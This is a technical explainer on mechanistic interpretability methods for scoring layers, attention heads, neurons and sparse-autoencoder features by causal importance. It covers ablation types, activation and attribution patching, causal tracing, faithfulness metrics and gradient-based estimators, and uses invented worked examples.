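# Feature-level and component-level methods for finding causally important parts of neural networks

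## Layers, features and what it means for a part to be causally important

Component-level and feature-level methods are techniques for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A component-level method scores parts defined by the network's architecture, such as whole layers. A feature-level method first trains an auxiliary network to split the activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) into many learned directions, and then scores those directions. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers apply both mostly to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The scores can help people choose where in a model to remove or monitor a behaviour.

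### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer adds to that vector twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block (a small feed-forward network; the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

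$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that mostly rescales the vector. Since each layer only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and blocks along the way. A last step turns it into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The sum also means that the output of an early head can reach a much later block directly, without passing through the parts in between.

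Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. An MLP block works on one position at a time: it expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and projects the result back down:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

One entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is an MLP neuron.

A researcher can score a layer, a head, an MLP block, an MLP neuron or a learned feature, and the number of parts grows quickly as they get smaller. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Feature dictionaries can be larger still. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million features for a single place in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production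 model of the AI company Anthropic.

Papers use the word "neuron" in two senses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a neuron is a hidden unit inside the MLP block, after the nonlinearity and before the projection back down. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), it is any coordinate of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses the word for the plain coordinates of a hidden vector. "Raw dimension" is a safer name for this second sense.

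The nonlinearity inside an MLP block acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those particular axes meaningful. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating all its axes and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. A finding about raw dimensions of the residual stream therefore need not hold for MLP neurons.

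### Why researchers looked below the component

Whole components contribute to many tasks. Li and Subramani tested this with circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. They extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then disabled each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of MLP neurons were far more specific to their tasks. This is partly unsurprising, since an MLP block holds thousands of neurons and removing it removes everything they do. A high score for a block therefore shows that something in it matters, but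 not which part.

Single neurons have a milder form of the same problem. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both. Researchers have repeatedly found such neurons, and the concepts often look unrelated to people.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. These overlapping features interfere little with one another if only a few are active at once. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. This explanation also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction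 in activation space and that the length along that direction gives the concept's strength.

Neither linear representation nor superposition is established as a general rule. Barez and colleagues list representations that do not fit the linear picture, and they describe superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. They cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, so the presence of such neurons does not prove superposition. Finding interpretable directions with a dictionary method does not prove it either, since the method can find them in a model without superposition.

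### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts the two hypotheses to work. Researchers pick one place in the network, say the residual stream after a certain layer, collect activation vectors $h$ there over a large body of text, and train a small network with two steps. An encoder computes a long list of feature activations,

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

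where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b.$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, the feature, and $f_i(h)$ is its strength on this input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the activations,

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|v_i\|_2 .$$

The penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero. Without the factor $\|v_i\|_2$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

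The dictionary has many more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had between 1 million and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. People or other models label each feature after training, based on the texts where it is strongest, because training itself doesn't give features meanings.

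The reconstruction is never perfect, so the exact decomposition has one more term:

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(h).$$

The error term $\varepsilon(h)$ is what the dictionary fails to capture, and it can be large. Marks and colleagues found that it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report only that the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the error could be up to about a third. Replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ means studying a slightly different model. Marks and colleagues instead keep the error term as a separate part with its own score. The sum is then exact, but some of the importance may be assigned to a part that nobody can interpret.

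With the error term kept, changing a feature is a simple operation. Setting $f_i$ to a new value $f_i'$ and leaving the rest alone gives

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i,$$

a shift along one direction, where an intervention on a component replaces a whole vector.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore describe the block's computation, while an SAE's features describe the activation vector at one point in the network.

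### Importance as the effect of an intervention

A part can be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still contribute nothing to it. To call a part causally important is to say that the output changes when someone changes the part. Marks and colleagues write this as an indirect effect. Take a measure $m$ of the model's output, a part $a$, an input $x$ and a replacement value $a'$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(x).$$

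The "do" means the experimenter sets the part's value directly and lets everything after it run as usual. A part's importance is defined only when $m$ and $a'$ are specified. Running the model once for every part takes a lot of compute, so large studies usually estimate these effects from gradients.

The most common choice for $m$ is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two main reasons for preferring it. First, the effects of parts that raise both logits equally cancel out. Second, the logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount wherever the model started, whereas adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty.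 But if the model favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and so raise the logit difference, even though the patch didn't help the model.

There are three common choices for the replacement value $a'$. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over some set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation uses the value the part takes on another specific prompt. Most authors call this last method activation patching, and some call it resample ablation.

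Zero ablation, which sets a part's output to zero, is the simplest and crudest option, because zero has no special meaning for that output. Later parts may depend on a constant that the ablated part always supplies, and without it they receive inputs unlike any they normally get. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation.

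Replacing a part's value with its mean, or with its counterfactual value from a second prompt, preserves whatever is constant across the prompts and removes only what varies, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The mean is still an artificial value, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes the objections that mean ablation can take the model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably and delete variation the model needs. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, because even part of a stricter test proved much harder to pass. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because the part actually takes them on some input. However, patching with these values can only find parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt helps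 define the question.

### A worked example

Mueller and colleagues illustrate a much-studied task with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should be continued with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt ends with "Mary gave an apple to" instead, and should be continued with "John". All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" a logit of 11.0 on the original prompt, so the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 4.0. On the counterfactual prompt, the difference is −2.0. Suppose also that each part adds its own amount to the logit difference and is unaffected by changes in other parts. Attention head A contributes +1.5 on the original prompt and −0.9 on the counterfactual. MLP block B contributes +2.0 on both, a constant bias towards "Mary" regardless of the prompt.

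To patch head A, we run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output, then run it on the original prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. The head's contribution falls from +1.5 to −0.9 and the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.6, so the effect is −2.4. Mean ablation instead uses the part's average output over the two prompts, which gives a contribution of +0.3 for head A.

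| Part and ablation | Contribution before | Contribution after | New logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, counterfactual | +1.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| Head A, mean | +1.5 | +0.3 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| Head A, zero | +1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Block B, counterfactual | +2.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Block B, mean | +2.0 | +2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Block B, zero | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Block B is the more important part under zero ablation but has no importance under the other two. None of the three is a mistake, because zero ablation measures a part's total contribution, while the others measure how much it contributes to distinguishing this sentence from other sentences.

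The choice of ablation can also change which connections count as important in real experiments. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the true circuit was known. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Earlier researchers had included that connection in the correct circuit, where it belongs under zero ablation, and had marked down three search algorithms that used counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to run the search and to define the correct circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

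### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising puts a counterfactual value into the original run and shows whether the part's normal value was necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts the original value into the counterfactual run and shows whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the toy model, both give the same result because the parts' effects simply add. Restoring head A in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference from −2.0 to 0.4, the same change of 2.4 as before. When parts interact, the two directions can give completely different results.

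Suppose a behaviour needs both of two parts, like an AND gate. Corrupting either part breaks the behaviour, so noising one at a time finds both. Restoring one part while the other stays corrupted doesn't bring the behaviour back, so denoising one at a time finds neither. If either part is enough alone, like an OR gate, denoising one at a time finds both. Corrupting one part does no harm because the other still works, so an experimenter who only noises single parts will conclude that neither matters.

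Real models can behave like OR gates. Some contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, the measured effect of patching head A would shrink from −2.4 to about −0.7, even though head A does the same thing as before when it isn't patched.

Denoising can also mislead because a late part's activation already incorporates the results of earlier parts. Restoring it may therefore restore the whole behaviour while the earlier parts stay corrupted. Sufficiency in this sense shows that the needed information passes through the part, but not that the part computes it.

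### Faithfulness and completeness

For a whole circuit $C$, researchers ask the same two questions of the set. Let $M$ be the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every part ablated, and let $m$ of a set be the average logit difference when everything outside that set is ablated. Then, in the form that Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

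Faithfulness is the score when only the circuit is kept, ideally 1, and completeness is the score when only the circuit is removed, ideally 0. Confusingly, a lower completeness score therefore means a more complete circuit.

If the circuit is head A alone and we use counterfactual ablation, the denominator is 4.0 − (−2.0) = 6.0. With only head A intact, the logit difference is 0.4, so faithfulness is 2.4/6.0 = 0.4. With only head A ablated, it is 1.6, so completeness is 3.6/6.0 = 0.6. When the effects of the parts simply add, the two scores always sum to 1, so the second adds no information. With the backup head included, they no longer sum to 1. Faithfulness stays at 0.4, since that test ablates the backup too, but completeness rises to about 0.88 because most of the behaviour survives without head A.

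The choice of baseline also affects the score. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score that does not subtract $m(\varnothing)$. For the original patch of head A, without a backup, this score is 1 − 1.6/4.0 = 0.6, although the drop of 2.4 is only 0.4 of the difference in $m$ between the two prompts.

Either ratio can fall outside the range 0 to 1. The discoverers of a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in the small model GPT-2 reported 87% faithfulness, but Miller and colleagues obtained values above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by varying the ablation. On some single prompts the figure reached tens of thousands of percent, so faithfulness can vary widely between prompts even when the average is near 100%.

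A circuit can also pass one test and fail the other for purely logical reasons. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works out the smallest set of connections needed for the best possible score on each test. Maximum faithfulness requires every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, since one working input is enough to preserve the behaviour. Maximum completeness requires every input to an OR gate, since the behaviour stops only when all of them are removed, but only one input to each AND gate, since removing one disables the gate. A search that optimises only faithfulness can therefore leave out every backup route in the model and still get a perfect faithfulness score.

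## How importance scores are computed for layers, components and features

Researchers use faithfulness and completeness to evaluate a circuit they have already chosen. To choose one, they usually compute a score for every part of the model and keep the parts that score highest. The number of model runs needed ranges from one to billions, depending on the score. Researchers can compute a score by changing the part and measuring the effect, by using a gradient to estimate that effect, or only by observing the model as it runs.

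### Removing a layer

Layer $\ell$ takes the residual stream state $h_{\ell-1}$ and adds $\Delta_\ell$ to it, producing $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$. A researcher can remove the layer in two ways. One is to set $h_\ell$ to zero, which also deletes what the token embedding and earlier layers contributed. The other is to delete only $\Delta_\ell$, so that $h_{\ell-1}$ passes on unchanged.

Zeroing the full state after a layer can give a very different score from deleting only what the layer adds. In an invented example, the state has two coordinates, $(10, 0)$ going in, and the layer adds $(0, 1)$. The logit difference is 0.2 times the first coordinate plus 2 times the second, which makes 4.0 after the layer. Zeroing the full state removes all 4.0, although half of that was present before the layer. Deleting only the layer's addition lowers the logit difference by 2.0.

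Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, remove layers in the narrower sense and use accuracy on a task as the output measure. If $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, their score is

$$R(\ell) = 1 - \frac{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{-\ell} - r,\ 0)}{\max(\mathrm{Acc} - r,\ 0)},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{-\ell}$ is the accuracy without layer $\ell$. On a four-choice test where the full model gets 75% right, a layer whose removal brings accuracy down to 65% scores 0.2, and one whose removal brings it down to chance scores 1. The score is negative if the model does better without the layer. It has no meaning if the full model is itself no better than chance. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it changes only when an answer flips, so a layer can shift every logit difference a little and still score 0.

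Either kind of removal takes one pass over the evaluation data per layer. A gradient gives a rough version of both scores for all layers at once. Write $g_\ell = \partial m / \partial h_\ell$ for the rate at which the output measure $m$ changes with each coordinate of the state. To first order, changing the state by a small $\delta$ changes $m$ by $g_\ell \cdot \delta$. Pretending that this still holds for a large change gives two scores:

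$$\text{full state: } g_\ell \cdot h_\ell, \qquad \text{addition only: } g_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell.$$

They can be computed from one forward pass and one backward pass. In the invented example, both are exact (4.0 and 2.0) because the output is a linear function of the state.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the full-state version, with the log-probability of the next token as $m$. It computes the score for every token at every candidate layer, picks the highest-scoring layer for each token, and trains an SAE on the selected states. Before picking, it subtracts the mean score across layers and divides by the standard deviation. This is meant to keep differences in gradient size between layers from biasing the choice, but it rescales all of a token's scores in the same way, so it can't change which layer scores highest.

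*Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls the addition-only version GateProbe. The method multiplies each layer's addition by a factor $\alpha$, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_\ell$, and takes the derivative of the training loss with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$, which equals $g_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell$. It then averages the absolute values over batches of data. A high score should mean that removing the layer changes the loss a lot, but the score doesn't show whether the loss would rise or fall because the absolute value drops the sign.

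### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a different kind of layer score in 2022. Instead of removing a state from a healthy run, causal tracing restores it in a damaged one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model recalls a fact, such as the city in "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used three kinds of run:

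1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter stores every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter sets the state at one layer and one token position back to its clean value and lets the rest of the model run on from there.

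The score of that state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with noise instead of using a counterfactual prompt. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

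As with other denoising methods, a high score doesn't show which layer is responsible for the effect, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately. As a further control, they restored a state while holding the later MLP blocks at that position at their corrupted values, which removes any effect that passes through those blocks. The method needs one restored run for each layer and token position, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 runs on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

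### Layer scores from observation alone

People who shrink models by deleting layers want something cheaper, and the usual choice is block influence, introduced in *ShortGPT* (2024). It compares the direction of the state before and after the layer:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1} \cdot h_\ell}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|\,\|h_\ell\|}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states, and the average is over all tokens in a text sample. A layer that barely changes the state's direction scores near 0 and is a candidate for deletion. *GatePrune* (2025) scores the attention and MLP halves of a layer separately, comparing the residual stream before and after each half's output is added. Scoring every layer takes only one forward pass over the sample.

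Block influence ignores the model's output. In the invented example, the state turns from $(10, 0)$ to $(10, 1)$, so block influence is about 0.005, even though the layer supplies half of the logit difference. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) tries to fix this by mapping the layer's contribution forward to the final layer or the logits before measuring the rotation. The mapping uses a matrix that approximates what the later layers do to a small change, and adds only one matrix product per layer.

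Probing is another observational method. A probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's frozen activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on new examples. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the layer, but not whether the model uses it. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) group probes with two other methods that identify layers without intervening on them. One is the mutual information between a layer's activations and the labels. The other is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate state to see what it would predict at that depth. To compare these methods with causal ones, they had to add their own intervention, which used noise to corrupt the components each method ranked highest.

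### Activation patching and its cost

To score every part exactly, a researcher patches each one separately, following the procedure used earlier on attention head A. The researcher can reuse the two unpatched runs for every part, so scoring them all takes two runs plus one per part.

Exact patching is practical for the layers of a small model, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the number of forward passes it needs grows quickly. A neuron at one token position counts as a different part from the same neuron at another position, so a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron-level parts. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each of these parts, repeated for every pair of prompts in the average.

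### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient. If $a$ is a part's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a' - a) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{x}.$$

A part's importance score is how much its activation changes between the two prompts, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. Two forward passes give the activations $a$ and $a'$ for every part, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to score any number of parts.

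Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of a part's effect on each prompt pair before averaging, so a part that helps on one prompt and hurts on another still scores high. A signed average would instead give the part's net effect, which can be near zero.

The estimate is exact when the output is linear in the part's activation, but it can be badly wrong when the part feeds directly into a nonlinear function. Attention is the standard example. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax function turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends.

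Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head adds 4 times its attention weight on one token to the logit difference, and that the match score for this token is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the counterfactual. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the true effect is −3.51. But the curve is almost flat at a match score of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $-8 \times 4 \times 0.0025$, or about −0.08, which makes an important head look negligible.

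### Integrated gradients

An obvious remedy is to take the slope at several points between the two values. With $Z$ steps, integrated gradients gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{z}{Z}(a - a')}.$$

Ten evenly spaced points bring the estimate for the attention head to −3.66, within about 4% of the true −3.51.

The two versions differ in what the experimenter changes in small steps. The activation version, which Marks and colleagues use, sets the part's own activation to each intermediate value and recomputes the later layers. Done for one part at a time, this approaches the exact patching effect as the steps get finer, because adding up slopes along a path recovers the total change. Changing all the parts of a layer together saves runs, but the scores then divide up the effect of the joint change. Parts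 in different layers can't share a run, because changing the earlier one would disturb the later one. The number of runs therefore grows with the number of steps times the number of layers.

The input version blends the embeddings of the two prompts instead, runs the whole network on each blend, and averages the gradients at each part. All layers share the same runs, so the number of runs depends only on the number of steps. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues use, a 32-layer model needs about five runs, compared with about 160 for the activation version. However, a part's activation may not move in a straight line from $a$ to $a'$ as the embeddings are blended, so more steps don't guarantee a better estimate of the patching effect.

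### AtP\*: two repairs to attribution patching

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, keeps the single gradient but fixes two situations in which attribution patching misses important parts.

The flat attention curve is one of them. When the part is a query or a key, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (\mathrm{attn}' - \mathrm{attn}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{attn}},$$

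where $\mathrm{attn}'$ are the weights with the patched query or key. In the invented case this gives $(0.119 - 0.998) \times 4$, which is the right answer. Doing it for every query and key in the model costs less than two extra forward passes.

The gradient estimate can also miss an important part when its effects nearly cancel. A part can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only +0.01, and the part drops far down the ranking. AtP\* reduces this problem with a procedure called GradDrop, which computes the estimate once for every layer in the model, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages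 the absolute values. (It also rescales slightly, because a part always scores zero when its own layer is blocked.) In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.00, which in a 24-layer model raises the average from 0.01 to about 0.05. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

Because GradDrop averages over blocked versions of the network, its score no longer estimates the effect of one particular intervention and is useful mainly for ranking. Kramár and colleagues use all these estimates to choose which parts to test exactly. They run exact patching on the top-ranked parts in order, which exposes any that scored too high. To check for parts that scored too low, they patch random subsets of the remaining parts and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given part with the average effect of those that don't. This gives a statistical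 upper limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the gradient itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but put a different coefficient in place of the gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho.$$

The coefficient $\rho$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. That method starts from the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. Its main principle is conservation, meaning that the total should be the same at every layer. Ordinary gradients break this rule at nonlinear operations. RelP restores it by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass:

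| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The vector divided by its size | The size |
| Activation function | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | A weighted sum of earlier tokens' vectors | The weights |
| Gate | A product of two activations | Nothing, but each factor gets half of the gradient |

Doubling the input vector of a normalisation step doesn't change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the input. Their dot product is therefore zero, and all the relevance is lost at that step. The full-state layer score $g_\ell \cdot h_\ell$ has the same flaw at the last layer. A normalisation step follows that layer, so its state always scores essentially zero, even though zeroing the state would wipe out the prediction. Treating the size of the input vector as a constant makes normalisation linear, which preserves the total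 relevance.

For an activation function, the rule replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. For example, the SiLU function is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from before. At $x = -1$, the true slope times $x$ is −0.07, whereas the rule gives −0.27, which is exactly the function's output. This step is therefore exact when the input changes to zero, but generally not when it changes to another value. At a gate, the rule halves the score each of the two factors receives, because otherwise each would receive the whole product and the total would double.

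A drawback of treating attention weights as constant is that queries and keys always score zero, because they affect the output only through those weights. Any earlier part whose only role is to change where a later head attends also scores zero. AtP\*, by contrast, includes special handling to score these parts accurately.

RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Arora and colleagues, who developed it independently, describe it as taking ordinary gradients in a replacement model whose nonlinear operations are made linear around the current input. The replacement model computes the same output as the original but has different gradients. In their experiments, integrated gradients needed ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

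### Connections and direct effects

The scores so far belong to parts, which are the nodes of a circuit. A circuit also has edges, the connections between parts. The input of each part is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ is simply one term of that sum. To patch an edge, the experimenter replaces $u$'s output with its counterfactual value in the input of $v$ and nowhere else. The gradient version, edge attribution patching, is

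$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}.$$

GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, but more than 11,000 possible connections (edges) between them. Exact patching therefore quickly becomes too slow for edges, while the gradient version needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score them all. Some methods train a mask over all edges at once instead of scoring each one separately.

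Under attribution patching, a part's node score equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, because the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. A part that raises the logit difference by 1.0 through one connection and lowers it by 1.0 through another therefore has a node score of zero but two large edge scores.

Edges, too, have an observational score. Information flow routes, in the form that Mueller and colleagues use, scores an edge by how much smaller the input of $v$ would be without $u$'s output:

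$$\mathrm{imp}(u, v) = \frac{\max(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_v - a_u\|_1,\ 0)}{\sum_{u'} \max(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_v - a_{u'}\|_1,\ 0)}.$$

Here $a_v$ is the input of $v$, $a_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The score uses only the vectors at that point, so an edge can score high even when nothing after $v$ affects the behaviour.

The last edge on any path goes from a part straight to the logits. Scoring that edge alone is called direct logit attribution. The final state is a sum of the parts' outputs, and apart from normalisation the step to the logits is linear, so each part's share of the logit difference is

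$$\mathrm{DLA}(u) = \frac{a_u \cdot (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{s},$$

where $w$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's logit and $s$ is the size by which the final normalisation divides, which the method holds fixed. One forward pass gives the shares of all parts.

Direct logit attribution does not measure indirect effects. Kramár and colleagues note that it is zero for every part at a token position before the last, and that it cannot find parts that affect the output only through later parts. It can also rate a part higher than activation patching would, because backup heads reduce the effect of patching but do not change the part's direct contribution.

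### The same formulas for features

None of these formulas depends on what kind of part $a$ is, so Marks and colleagues apply them to SAE features and error terms as well. Since feature $i$ moves the state only along $v_i$, its gradient is $v_i \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient for the whole vector. Attribution patching then becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = (f'_i - f_i)\,(v_i \cdot g).$$

Once the backward pass has produced $g$, scoring each feature takes one dot product. Integrated gradients and RelP can be applied to features in the same way, as can direct logit attribution for features of the residual stream's final state or of the outputs that sum to it.

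Adding up the scores of all the features and the error term gives

$$\sum_i (f'_i - f_i)(v_i \cdot g) + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)\cdot g = (h' - h) \cdot g,$$

which is the attribution score of the whole vector. Feature scores of this kind are therefore a breakdown of the component's score. An MLP block with a score of −2.4 might break down into one feature at −3.0, another at +0.9 and an error term at −0.3. The block's single number hides the opposition between the two features, and also the share that belongs to no feature at all.

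Features are easier to score than components because most features are inactive on any given token. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero, so there is no need to test it. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active features per token for an MLP block of 500 neurons. At that scale, it is practical to patch every active feature exactly.

Features also suit unpaired data. When there is no counterfactual prompt, both Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues compare each part with zero, replacing $a' - a$ with $-a$ (or with $a$, if a positive score should mean that the part helps). Zero is the most common value of an SAE feature and means that the feature is absent, whereas it is an artificial value for the output of an attention head. Word positions in unpaired text also don't match across examples, so Marks and colleagues sum each feature's effects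 over all positions before averaging over examples.

### Observational scores for features

Many studies choose features without measuring any effect on the output. They take texts with a label $y$, say 1 for texts that express a certain concept and 0 for the rest, record the feature activations, and look for features that go with the label. There are three common scores:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, y)}{\sigma_{f_i}\,\sigma_y}, \qquad d_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid y = 0], \qquad P(y = 1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i + c\Big).$$

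The correlation $r_i$ measures how closely a feature follows the label, regardless of the feature's scale. The class-mean difference $d_i$ is in the feature's own units, so it favours features with large activations. The probe weight $w_i$ comes from a classifier trained on all the features together, so it depends on which other features are included. If two features are nearly identical, the classifier may split the weight between them or put it all on one, depending on how training penalises large weights. Weights are also comparable only after the features are rescaled to the same spread.

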